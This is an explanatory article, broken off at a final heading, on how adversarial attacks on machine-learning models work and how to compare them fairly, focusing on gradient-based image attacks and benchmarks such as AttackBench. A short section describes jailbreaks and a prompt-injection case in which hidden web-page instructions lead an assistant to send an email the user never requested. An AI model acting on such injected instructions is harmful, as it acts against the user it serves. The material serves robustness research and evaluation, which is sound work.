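# Evaluating adversarial attacks in harder settings and choosing which attack to use

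## What is an adversarial attack, and why do people rank attacks?

An adversarial attack is a procedure that searches for inputs on which a machine-learning model fails in a specified way. Research on these attacks took shape in image recognition after Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that a neural network would misclassify a picture after a change too slight for a person to see. Researchers have since found such inputs, called adversarial examples, for speech recognisers, malware detectors and the language models behind chatbots. Some people run attacks to do harm, while developers and researchers run them to find out how much a model can withstand. Developers and researchers rank attacks because a weak one finds few failures and makes the model look safer than it is.

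The standard example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy raised or lowered a photograph's pixel values by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record. A person sees no difference, but the image classifier GoogLeNet changed its label from "panda" to "gibbon" (recounted in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

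A language model fails by giving an unwanted response rather than a wrong label. Suppose a developer has trained a chatbot to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions. An input that gets the chatbot to comply anyway is a jailbreak, and any procedure for finding one is an attack. Prompt injection works through material that the model reads. For example, someone hides instructions in a web page, and an assistant that reads the page for a user then sends an email the user never asked for.

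### The threat model

A claim that a model is robust means little without a threat model, which describes the attacker the model is supposed to withstand. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Capabilities include access to the model, the permitted changes to the input, and resources such as computing time. Carlini and colleagues point out that without a threat model, a robustness claim is either impossible to falsify or trivially easy to falsify, for instance by altering a picture so heavily that it no longer shows the same thing.

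Attackers have different goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong answer. A malware author wants only one kind of error, in which a malicious file is classified as harmless. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, also sorts attacks by the type of system and the stage of its life cycle at which they occur, since an attacker can tamper with training data as well as with inputs to a finished model.

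Attacks differ in how much access the attacker has to the target model. A white-box attack uses the model's weights and its gradients, which are the rates at which the output changes as each input value changes. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, which may be a full set of probabilities or just the winning label. In a transfer attack, the attacker works on a different model that they can inspect, then applies the result to the target. This often works because separately trained models tend to fail on the same inputs. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume that the attacker knows how a defence works. They take this rule from cryptography, where the designer may keep a key secret but not the method.

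### How large is a change?

For images, the threat model usually caps the perturbation size, meaning how far the changed input lies from the original. Write the change as a list of numbers $\delta$, one per pixel. The general formula is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With $p=1$ it adds up the sizes of all the changes, and with $p=2$ it gives ordinary straight-line distance. Two limiting cases have their own definitions: $\ell_0$ counts the pixels that changed at all, and $\ell_\infty$ is the largest change to any one pixel. Take an image of three grey pixels with brightness (0.50, 0.20, 0.80) on a scale from 0 to 1, and change it in three ways:

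| Change | $\ell_0$ | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+0.03, −0.04, 0) | 2 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| (+0.04, +0.04, +0.04) | 3 | 0.12 | 0.069 | 0.04 |
| (0, +0.10, 0) | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The last change is the smallest under $\ell_0$ and the largest under $\ell_\infty$. An $\ell_\infty$ limit therefore allows faint changes everywhere, while an $\ell_0$ limit allows drastic changes in a few places. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) built separate attacks for $\ell_0$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$, but they acknowledge that no such measure matches human perception perfectly. Researchers usually use a few standard limits. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, allows 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ or 0.5 in $\ell_2$ on CIFAR-10, a set of small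 pictures in ten classes, and 4/255 in $\ell_\infty$ on the larger photographs of ImageNet. Outside images, such limits may make no sense, because a malware author, for example, can rewrite any amount of a file as long as the malware still works.

### The gradient step, once and repeated

Goodfellow and colleagues found their panda with a single calculation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

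$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's weights, and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, the direction in which the loss rises. FGSM uses only the direction and moves every pixel by the full allowance $\varepsilon$.

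The attack can be worked out by hand for logistic regression on the three-pixel image. The score is $4x_1 - 6x_2 + 2x_3 - 2$, a positive score means "cat", and "cat" is the correct label. The image (0.50, 0.20, 0.80) scores 2.0 − 1.2 + 1.6 − 2.0 = 0.4, which gives "cat" a probability of about 60%. The gradient of the logistic loss is about (−1.6, +2.4, −0.8), so the signs are (−, +, −). Moving each pixel by $\varepsilon = 0.05$ in the direction of its sign gives (0.45, 0.25, 0.75). The new score is 1.8 − 1.5 + 1.5 − 2.0 = −0.2, so the model no longer classifies the image as "cat".

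Each pixel changed by only 0.05, but all three changes lowered the score, by a total of 0.05 × (4 + 6 + 2) = 0.6. In an image with 3,000 pixel values and weights of the same average size, changing each value by 0.05 in the same way would lower the score by 600. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples exist because many tiny effects add up like this. This also explains why random noise is a weak attack, since random changes mostly cancel out.

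For logistic regression the FGSM step is the worst possible change within the limit. Deep networks bend, so the gradient at the starting point can be a poor guide to what happens a little further on. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, $S$ is the set of permitted changes, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any point outside the limit to the nearest permitted one. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the projection clips each pixel to its permitted range. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.02$, three downward steps would take the first pixel from 0.50 to 0.44, and the projection returns it to 0.45. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD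 from as many as 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the final losses were close together. From these experiments, they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they allowed that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

The same loop serves defence. In adversarial training the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the right answer on the attacked inputs, which Mądry and colleagues write as a contest:

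$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The attack approximates the inner maximum, and training minimizes the resulting loss. An early version of this training by Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error rate on FGSM inputs from 89.4% to 17.9% on handwritten digits. That improvement may not carry over to stronger attacks, since Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained on FGSM inputs with a large $\varepsilon$ overfit to those inputs and showed no robustness against PGD.

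### Largest error or smallest change

FGSM and PGD limit the size of the perturbation and look for the one that does the most harm within that limit. Another family of attacks looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the model fail. On the three-pixel model, a fixed-size attack with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ (about 0.031) is unsuccessful because it lowers the score by only 0.38, which leaves it just above zero. A minimum-size attack finds the distance to the boundary, which is just over 0.033 in $\ell_\infty$ or about 0.053 in $\ell_2$. If the attacker can change only one pixel, the smallest change that works is to brighten the second pixel by 0.067.

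The two families naturally report different things. For a fixed-size attack the usual figure is the attack success rate (ASR), which Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, define as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \mathbb{1}[d_x \le \varepsilon]$$

where $D$ is the test set and $d_x$ the size of the successful change found for input $x$. Robust accuracy is one minus this. For minimum-size attacks people more often quote the median $d_x$, the size at which half the attempts succeed. Suppose the distances for five images are 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09, the zero standing for an image that the model gets wrong unaided. The median is 0.02. At 8/255 the ASR is three in five, so robust accuracy is 40%. A minimum-size attack thus yields a success rate at every limit, while one run of a fixed-size attack yields it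 at one.

### Attacks on language models

Little of this geometry carries over to text. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper sceptical of progress in the field, points out that limiting the size of the change made sense for images because the right answer depends on the picture. A chatbot's developer wants it never to give bomb-making instructions, whatever the input looks like, so researchers almost always let the attacker write anything. Text also changes in discrete steps, from one word to another, which makes gradients a much poorer guide. "Harmful" has no formal definition, so a person or a program has to judge each response.

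The main families differ in what the attacker needs and what the attempt costs:

| Family | Access needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided search | Weights and gradients, of the target or of a substitute model | Forward and backward passes (queries) |
| Repeated sampling | Responses only | One target call per try |
| Rewriting by an attacker model | Responses only | Target calls, plus running the attacker model |
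| Fixed templates | Responses only | One target call per template |
| Human testers | Responses only | People's time, plus target calls |

A target call is one response from the model under attack. *Fair ASR* (2026), a comparison of black-box jailbreaks, uses target calls as its common unit. It reports success after 100 calls for sampling attacks and attacker models, while template attacks get as many calls as they have templates. Human effort is hard to measure this way, yet Rando and colleagues, citing work from 2024, hold that people are still better than automated methods at finding the worst inputs. Automated methods were better than people at this for image classifiers.

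### Why a failed attack proves little

A successful attack proves that the model can be fooled on that input, and anyone can check this by running the model on the altered picture. When an attack fails, there may be no harmful change within the limit, or the search may have missed one. True robust accuracy is the share of inputs on which the model answers correctly under every permitted change, and computing it exactly is generally intractable. Testers instead measure accuracy on the changes their attack finds, which gives an upper bound on true robust accuracy because the attack may miss harmful changes.

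*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) expresses this in terms of loss. Let $L(\theta)$ be the average loss under the worst permitted changes and $\hat{L}(\theta, f)$ the average loss under the changes that attack $f$ finds. The paper calls the gap $L(\theta) - \hat{L}(\theta, f)$, which is never negative, the model's obscurity to $f$. Ordinary test error is an unbiased estimate of the true error and converges to it as the test set grows, but only a better attack can reduce obscurity.

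How robust a defence appears can depend heavily on the attack used to test it. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then wrote new attacks that succeeded on every image. Uesato and colleagues re-tested several published defences with a gradient-free search. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy under attack of a defence called PixelDefend fell from 75% to under 10%, while that of a network with Mądry-style adversarial training stayed close to its original 47%. Someone relying on the weaker evaluation would have chosen PixelDefend, the less robust of the two.

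Results from a single network make the same point. Mądry and colleagues tested one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a copy without adversarial training | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from an independently trained copy | 64.2% |
| FGSM, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
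| PGD, 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |

All the accuracies measured under attack are valid upper bounds on robust accuracy for the same white-box threat model, and 45.8% is the most informative because it is the lowest. Among attacks that obey the same rules, the better one is therefore the one that lowers accuracy more. Certification methods give lower bounds by proving that no permitted change can succeed on some share of inputs, but Croce and colleagues note that they often underestimate robustness by a wide margin.

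### An instrument and an impersonation

So far we have treated attacks as a way to measure worst-case robustness, which matters even when nobody is attacking the system. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has less than a 0.1% chance of seeing the failure, but a directed search may well find it.

People also use attacks to represent a likely attacker. A spammer trying to get past a mail filter can't see its weights and has a limited number of attempts, and the company that runs the filter wants to know how often he will succeed. In the table above, the transfer attack from an ordinary copy of the network leaves 86.0% accuracy, so it is nearly worthless for measuring robustness. But if the likely attacker has only such a copy, 86.0% is a fairer forecast of the network's accuracy against him than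 45.8%, until he finds a better copy.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) criticizes AutoAttack, the bundle of four attacks behind the RobustBench leaderboard. It finds that even simple software detectors catch nearly all the images AutoAttack alters at 8/255, so a real intruder who used it would rarely succeed. This seems right as a criticism of AutoAttack's realism, but AutoAttack is still useful for the leaderboard, which measures whether the classifier errs, not whether a separate detector flags the image. The finding also doesn't show that detectors would stop an intruder who planned for them. Rando and colleagues note that newer attacks defeated earlier detectors of adversarial images.

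### Easy and harder settings

How hard it is for an attack to succeed depends on the target, the limits and the judge. In an easy setting, the target is undefended or some years old, the limits are loose and the judge is lenient. A harder setting has a defended target (such as an adversarially trained classifier or a chatbot behind filters), tight limits on the perturbation size or the number of calls, and a strict judge.

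Easy settings make it hard to tell attacks apart. Goodfellow and colleagues drove a simple undefended classifier of handwritten digits to 99.9% error with one FGSM step that could change each pixel by up to 0.25, so a much better attack could have raised the error by at most 0.1 percentage points. Limits can also be so loose that comparing attacks is meaningless. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey. For language models, much of the problem is lenient judging. According to Rando and colleagues, many implementations count every response that is not a refusal as a success, even when its content is harmless.

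## How can two attacks be compared fairly?

To compare two attacks fairly, a tester has to run both on the same models and images, give them the same amount of computation and score them by the same measure. Papers that introduce an attack have rarely done all of this when reporting that it beats its predecessors. Cinà and colleagues found that the experiments differed in their models, metrics, code and amounts of computation. They built AttackBench to rerun the attacks under one set of conditions.

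### How a new attack comes out ahead

The choice of metric can decide which attack looks better. Some papers report the success rate at one perturbation size, while others report the median size needed to succeed. Suppose that on four inputs attack A needs perturbations of size 1, 2, 6 and 4, while attack B needs 3, 3, 3 and 5. At size 3, B succeeds on 75% of the inputs and A on 50%. At size 2, A still succeeds on 50%, but B succeeds on none. The median is 3 for both. The inventor of either attack could therefore report an accurate success rate that favors their own.

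Authors also choose the target models and the attack settings. An attack that does well against one defence can fail against another. Most attacks have a step size and other parameters that affect the result, so an author who tunes only the new attack is partly measuring the effect of tuning.

Limiting two attacks to the same number of iterations doesn't ensure equal computation, because some attacks do more in each iteration. A PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass, which count as two queries. Other attacks restart from several random points or search for good settings as they run, and each of their iterations can take many more queries. The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW), for instance, repeats its whole search with different values of a constant that balances the size of the perturbation against the attack's success.

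Differences in code can also make a comparison unfair. Researchers often take rival attacks from a public library, whose programmers may have rewritten them without checking the results against the original. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that such rewrites can introduce bugs or weaken an attack without anyone noticing.

### A wrapper that counts queries

AttackBench puts a wrapper around the target model and leaves the code of each attack unchanged. The wrapper passes inputs and outputs through unaltered and counts the forward and backward passes for each image. The limit is 2,000 queries per image, which is equivalent to 1,000 steps of PGD. Cinà and colleagues explain in the extended version of their paper that once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct label for every forward pass and a gradient of zero for every backward pass.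 This lets the attack finish without crashing but prevents it from making further progress.

The wrapper also keeps the smallest successful perturbation from the whole run. Many implementations return the perturbation from the last iteration, even if an earlier one was better. Keeping the best one tests the search method more fairly, but it also means an attack can do better in AttackBench than the same code does without the wrapper.

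Attacks with a fixed perturbation size, such as PGD, don't find the smallest perturbation that works, so AttackBench runs them at a series of sizes. It starts at 1/255 for $\ell_\infty$, doubles the size after a failure and halves it after a success. Once it has one size that fails and one that works, it tries the midpoint, and so on for ten runs in all. The ten runs share the 2,000 queries, so each gets about 200. A tester who only wants to know a model's accuracy at 8/255 could spend all 2,000 queries at that size, and the best attack for that job may not be the one AttackBench ranks first.

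Cinà and colleagues ran the attacks with their default settings. The main exception was CW, which they shortened because its usual 10,000 steps were too many for the comparison. Using defaults stops anyone from tuning the attack they favour, but a default chosen for a long run may do badly in a short one.

The targets are nine image classifiers. Five are CIFAR-10 models: one undefended, two trained with forms of adversarial training, one with a certified defence and one whose defence obscures its gradients. The other four are ImageNet models, three of them adversarially trained. The attacks run on the whole CIFAR-10 test set and on 5,000 ImageNet images. Comparisons of attacks on language models give each attack the same number of target calls, rather than the same number of queries.

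### From a curve to a score

AttackBench avoids choosing one perturbation size by using all of them. For attack $a$, let $d_a(x)$ be the smallest successful perturbation it finds for input $x$, with $d_a(x) = 0$ if the model gets $x$ wrong unaided. Write $\rho_a(\varepsilon)$ for the robust accuracy under attack $a$ at size $\varepsilon$. Plotted against $\varepsilon$, it gives a curve that starts at the model's clean accuracy, $\rho(0)$, and falls as the permitted change grows. A better attack makes it fall sooner. The attack frontier is the curve of an imaginary attack $a^*$ that achieves, on each input, the smallest perturbation found by any attack in the pool. In the four-input example, the frontier distances are 1, 2, 3 and 4:

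| Perturbation size | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy under A | 100% | 75% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| Robust accuracy under B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 25% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Frontier | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The frontier reaches zero at a size $\varepsilon_0$, which is 4 here. The area under an attack's curve from 0 to $\varepsilon_0$ is the average of its distances, counting any distance above $\varepsilon_0$ as $\varepsilon_0$. The area is (1 + 2 + 4 + 4)/4 = 2.75 for A, (3 + 3 + 3 + 4)/4 = 3.25 for B, and 2.5 for the frontier.

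An attack that never succeeds leaves the curve flat at $\rho(0)$, so the area under it is the whole rectangle $\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0$. The optimality score measures how much of this rectangle an attack removes, compared with how much the frontier removes:

$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - \text{Area}_a}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - \text{Area}_{a^*}}$$

The rectangle in the example has an area of 4. Attack A scores (4 − 2.75)/(4 − 2.5) = 0.83 and B scores (4 − 3.25)/(4 − 2.5) = 0.50. A therefore does better over the whole curve, although B was ahead at size 3.

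The formula printed in *AttackBench* has $\rho(\varepsilon_0)$ in place of $\rho(0)$. This looks like a misprint, because the accompanying text describes the term as the clean accuracy. The printed version can't be right, since the frontier's robust accuracy at $\varepsilon_0$ is zero by definition. The rectangle would have no area, and B, the worse attack, would score 1.3, while A would score 2.75/2.5 = 1.1. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) prints the formula with $\rho(0)$.

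The same score can be written without any areas. Over the inputs that the model classifies correctly unaided, it equals

$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{\sum_x \max\big(0,\ \varepsilon_0 - d_a(x)\big)}{\sum_x \big(\varepsilon_0 - d_{a^*}(x)\big)}$$

An attack gets no credit for an input on which it needs a perturbation of size $\varepsilon_0$ or more, so A's perturbation of size 6 counts the same as a failure. The value of $\varepsilon_0$ depends entirely on the hardest input in the test set. If we add a fifth input on which both attacks need a perturbation of size 20, A's score rises to 0.96 and B's to 0.94, although neither attack has changed. Two attacks can therefore both score in the high nineties and still differ considerably on most of the images.

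Still, the score reflects differences that the success rate alone does not. Almost any attack can succeed when the perturbation size is unlimited. Against one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, an $\ell_\infty$ version of CW succeeded on every image but scored only 0.006 because its perturbations were so large.

AttackBench then averages the scores over the models for each dataset, which can hide large differences between models. For example, the FAB attack scored about 0.98 in $\ell_\infty$ against that same CIFAR-10 model, but under 0.01 against the model that obscures its gradients.

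Curves matter for ranking models as well as attacks. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences with AutoAttack and found that 17 of them shifted by at least five places under $\ell_2$ when the perturbation size differed from RobustBench's standard value.

### Which attacks lead

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six public libraries and from the inventors' own code. They put the total at 815 experiments, although the counts they itemise (510 on CIFAR-10 and 140 on ImageNet) add up to 650. The two best attacks for each norm, with their average scores, were:

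| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$ | σ-zero 0.984, FMN 0.853 | σ-zero 0.998, FMN 0.875 |
| $\ell_1$ | PDPGD 0.932, APGD 0.909 | APGD 0.980, PDPGD 0.973 |
| $\ell_2$ | DDN 0.929, APGD 0.929 | DDN 0.986, APGD-t 0.981 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | APGD-t 0.976, APGD 0.975 | APGD-t 0.992, PDPGD and FMN 0.982 |

APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. APGD-t runs it towards several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result. The other attacks in the table search for the smallest perturbation directly.

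Only σ-zero has a clear lead. For example, the order of APGD and APGD-t on CIFAR-10 reverses when the images are processed one at a time instead of in batches of 128. No attack scored 1, so each missed a smaller perturbation that another attack found. This is the argument for combining attacks, which Scionis and colleagues extend by dividing one query budget among several attacks.

Nearly all the top-ranked attacks rescale the gradient so that its size doesn't determine how far each step goes, and none uses a fixed step size. Both are plausible reasons for their success, but the attacks also differ in many other ways, and AttackBench didn't change one component at a time.

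Attacks that use the same number of queries can differ in running time. On ImageNet in $\ell_1$, APGD used fewer queries per image than PDPGD (about 1,370 against 2,000) but took about three times as long (1,086 seconds against 339). APGD's result was better by 0.007, so PDPGD would be the better choice for most purposes.

AttackBench is meant to stop people from favouring their own attacks, but the inventors of σ-zero, DDN and FMN helped write it, and it ranks their attacks first in two of the four norms. The shared wrapper and public code make crude favouritism unlikely, though the step budget may still give these attacks an advantage. AttackBench cites four earlier papers for its budget of 1,000 steps, and three of them share authors with it, including the papers on DDN and FMN. The default settings of these attacks may therefore suit that budget. Runs at several budgets would show whether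 the ranking holds.

### One attack, several implementations

Two implementations of the same attack can differ more in score than two different attacks. On CIFAR-10 in $\ell_1$, APGD scored 0.909 in the original code and 0.26 in ART, a widely available library. The gap came from a default setting in ART, which starts the attack from five random points instead of one. ART therefore uses more queries at each perturbation size and reaches the query limit before it has tried the smaller sizes. With unlimited queries, the extra starts might have helped.

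However, the inventors' code isn't always the best version. On ImageNet, their APGD scored 0.362 in $\ell_2$ and 0.391 in $\ell_\infty$, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 0.959 and 0.970. Cinà and colleagues note that the two versions maximise different loss functions by default, but they report no test of whether this caused the gap.

The code for FAB and CW wastes queries by computing two gradients separately when one backward pass would be enough, so these attacks complete fewer steps before they reach the query limit.

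The paper claims to have found five programming errors and describes three, all of which make an attack crash:

- The original code of the Brendel-Bethge attack crashes unless every image is misclassified at the start.
- DeepFool in the TorchAttacks library crashes on certain labels when it processes images in batches.
- The $\ell_0$ version of FMN in the Foolbox library crashes while it is projecting a perturbation back into the permitted range.

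The extended tables also show a failure that is harder to notice than a crash. When TorchAttacks' version of APGD ran in batches, it made one forward pass per image and no backward passes, so it never searched for an adversarial example. When it ran on one image at a time, it scored 0.985 and matched the best versions. A tester who ran it in batches and didn't check the query counts would have concluded that the model was highly robust.

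The same tables show a problem with the scores. Against one model with adversarial training, the APGD version that never searched succeeded on 10.1% of the images, yet its printed score is 0.617. The formula should give a score near zero to an attack that fails so often. Other attacks with very low success rates also have middling scores, and Cinà and colleagues don't explain them. The top of the ranking is more reliable, because every attack that came first succeeded on at least 99.8% of images.

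### How close is the frontier to the true minimum?

The main weakness of the optimality score is that the frontier reflects only the best results of the attacks tried. As Scionis and colleagues note, the frontier's distances are upper bounds on the true smallest perturbations, so a score of 1 means only that no attack in the pool did better.

A new attack can therefore lower the scores of the others. Suppose a third attack, C, fools the model on the four inputs in the example with perturbations of size 1, 1, 1 and 2. The frontier now reaches zero at size 2. Attack A's score drops from 0.83 to 0.33 and B's from 0.50 to 0, although both attacks find the same perturbations as before. Scores from different editions of a leaderboard are comparable only if they are recalculated against the same frontier, as AttackBench does whenever a new attack improves the frontier.

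For small networks, an exact solver can find the true minimum perturbation. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) compared one such solver, MIPVerify, with a pool of seven heuristic methods, which are not guaranteed to find the minimum: PGD, CW, DeepFool, Brendel-Bethge, a single-step gradient attack, an iterated version of it, and random noise. For each image they kept the smallest perturbation that any of the seven found, so their pool result is an attack frontier in the sense used here.

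The test covered about 2,250 images each from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 18 small networks, some with adversarial training and some without. All distances were in $\ell_\infty$. The pool came close to the true minimum:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average excess over the true minimum, slow settings | 4.09% | 2.21% |
| Average excess over the true minimum, fast settings | 4.65% | 2.04% |
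| Share of images within 1/255 of the true minimum, slow settings | 79.8% | 98.4% |

The error was also so regular that a straight line fitted to the heuristic distances predicted the exact ones almost perfectly, with an average $R^2$ above 0.99 on both datasets. One could therefore use the line to correct much of the error. Dropping random noise and the single-step attack from the pool barely changed the fit, and Marro and Lombardi conclude that the choice of attacks matters more than their number.

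An error of this size would have little effect on the ranking. If every true minimum in the four-input example were 4% below the frontier, A's score would fall from 0.83 to 0.81 and B's from 0.50 to 0.44, leaving their order unchanged.

It is unclear whether the error is this small for the models in AttackBench. Marro and Lombardi's networks had between 2,000 and 80,000 parameters, and the CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary training classified only about half of the clean images correctly. The solver failed to prove an exact minimum for 12% of the MNIST examples and 16% of the CIFAR-10 ones. The averages leave out these examples, which may be the ones where heuristic attacks do worst. Finding exact minimums is mostly infeasible for larger networks. The solver runs and the slow version of the pool together took about 45,000 core-hours on a computing cluster, while the fast version of the pool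 took about eight hours on a desktop. Marro and Lombardi also prove that deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance is NP-complete for networks built from the common ReLU unit. No known method solves every such problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Defences that defeat the whole pool at once are more worrying. AttackBench contains only gradient-based attacks, and one of its nine models has a defence that obscures gradients. Uesato and colleagues' gradient-free search lowered PixelDefend's accuracy, and a frontier built only from weaker attacks would have missed most of that drop. Marro and Lombardi tested only ordinary and adversarial training, so we can't assume that the small error they found holds for defences of this kind.

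## Does the best attack on an undefended model stay the best on a hardened one?

The best attack on an undefended model often doesn't stay the best on a hardened one. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, ranked 576 attacks on undefended models and again on adversarially trained versions of the same models. On MNIST, with changes measured in $\ell_2$, the ten best attacks on the undefended model had a median rank of 445 on the hardened one. They did worse than ten attacks picked at random, which would have a median rank of about 288.

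The paper gives this case as an example from more than 400 combinations of dataset, norm and cost, so it is probably one of the more extreme ones. Other rankings carried over well.

### Attacks built from interchangeable parts

Sheatsley and colleagues took eight known attacks apart and described each as a set of choices from the same short menu:

| Component | Options |
|---|---|
| Loss | Cross-entropy, Carlini-Wagner, logit ratio, or just the correct class's score |
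| Saliency map | Jacobian map, DeepFool map, none |
| Norm that shapes each step | $\ell_0$, $\ell_2$, $\ell_\infty$ |
| Random start | Yes, no |
| Change of variables | Yes, no |
| Step rule | Plain gradient descent, Adam, momentum, backward step |

A saliency map is a rule for deciding which input values to change. It uses the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each input value affects each class's score. The change of variables from CW rewrites the input so that its values can't leave the valid range. A random start shifts the input randomly once before the search begins. Adam is an optimizer that adapts the step size for each input value separately.

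PGD, for example, combines cross-entropy, no saliency map, $\ell_\infty$ steps, a random start and plain gradient descent. Choosing one option for each component gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 576 possible attacks, and the paper counts 568 of them as new.

Some of the new attacks are similar to old ones. On an undefended MNIST model, the attack that pushed accuracy below 1% with the smallest $\ell_2$ change was a version of APGD with the logit-ratio loss, $\ell_2$ steps and no random start. It needed half the change that CW did. However, Sheatsley and colleagues had fixed the constant that CW normally searches for, because the search would have made CW too slow to compare with the other attacks.

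They ran the attacks on seven datasets. Three contain small images: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing in the same format) and CIFAR-10. The other four are tables of features. One describes phishing websites, one malware in computer memory, and two (NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15) network traffic that may include intrusions. The tables have 41 to 58 features, compared with 784 pixels in MNIST and 3,072 pixel values in CIFAR-10. Each attack ran for 1,000 steps in each of ten trials, although most stopped improving within 100 steps.

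### Adding time to the cost

An attacker may care about speed as well as the size of the change. Sheatsley and colleagues therefore define the cost of an adversarial example as

$$B = \|\delta\|_p + \theta\,T$$

where $T$ is the computing time and $\theta$ is the weight on time. Suppose one attack needs a change of 0.20 and 0.1 units of time, while another needs a change of 0.15 and 0.3 units of time. With $\theta = 0$, the usual assumption, the second attack is cheaper. With $\theta = 1$ the costs are 0.30 and 0.45, and the first is cheaper. The experiments vary $\theta$ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. The number has no natural scale, since it converts time into distance, so $\theta = 2$ doesn't correspond to any particular attacker.

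To rank the attacks, Sheatsley and colleagues compare accuracy curves much as AttackBench later did, but plot them against this cost. Their counterpart to the attack frontier is the Pareto Ensemble Attack (PEA), whose accuracy at each cost is the lowest that any single attack achieves. If $\rho_a(b)$ is the accuracy under attack $a$ at cost $b$, an attack's shortfall is the area between its curve and the PEA's:

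$$\text{shortfall}(a) = \int \Big(\rho_a(b) - \min_{a'} \rho_{a'}(b)\Big)\,db$$

The attack with the smallest shortfall ranks first. None of the 576 attacks was best at every cost on its own.

The PEA chooses one attack for the whole test set at each cost, whereas AttackBench's frontier chooses separately for each input. In the previous section's four-input example, attacks A and B each leave 25% accuracy at size 4, so the PEA does too. The frontier leaves 0%, because each attack succeeds on the input where the other fails. Up to size 6, A's shortfall is 0.50 and B's is 0.75, so A ranks first.

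Ranking by area avoids an odd result of the older method, which ranks attacks by how large a change they need to push accuracy below 1%. On undefended MNIST, DeepFool and FAB cut accuracy steeply with almost no change to the images but never got it below 1%, so the older method ranked them 136th and 137th of the 192 attacks with $\ell_2$ steps.

### Comparing two rankings

Sheatsley and colleagues use Spearman's rank correlation to measure how far two rankings agree. *SWE-ABS* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks that uses the same statistic, gives the formula for $n$ competitors as

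$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between competitor $i$'s two ranks. The result is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Here are five attacks ranked on two models:

| Attack | Rank on undefended model | Rank on hardened model | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 |
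| E | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squares add up to 20, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 20)/(5 × 24) = 0. The leader's fall alone caused this, since the other four attacks kept their order.

When many attacks are compared, the correlation between the two rankings can be high even if the best attacks fall far down the list. If the top ten of 576 attacks drop together to ranks 441 to 450 and the rest keep their order, the correlation is still 0.94. A tester who wants to pick one attack should therefore look at the top ranks separately.

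### Where the rankings carried over

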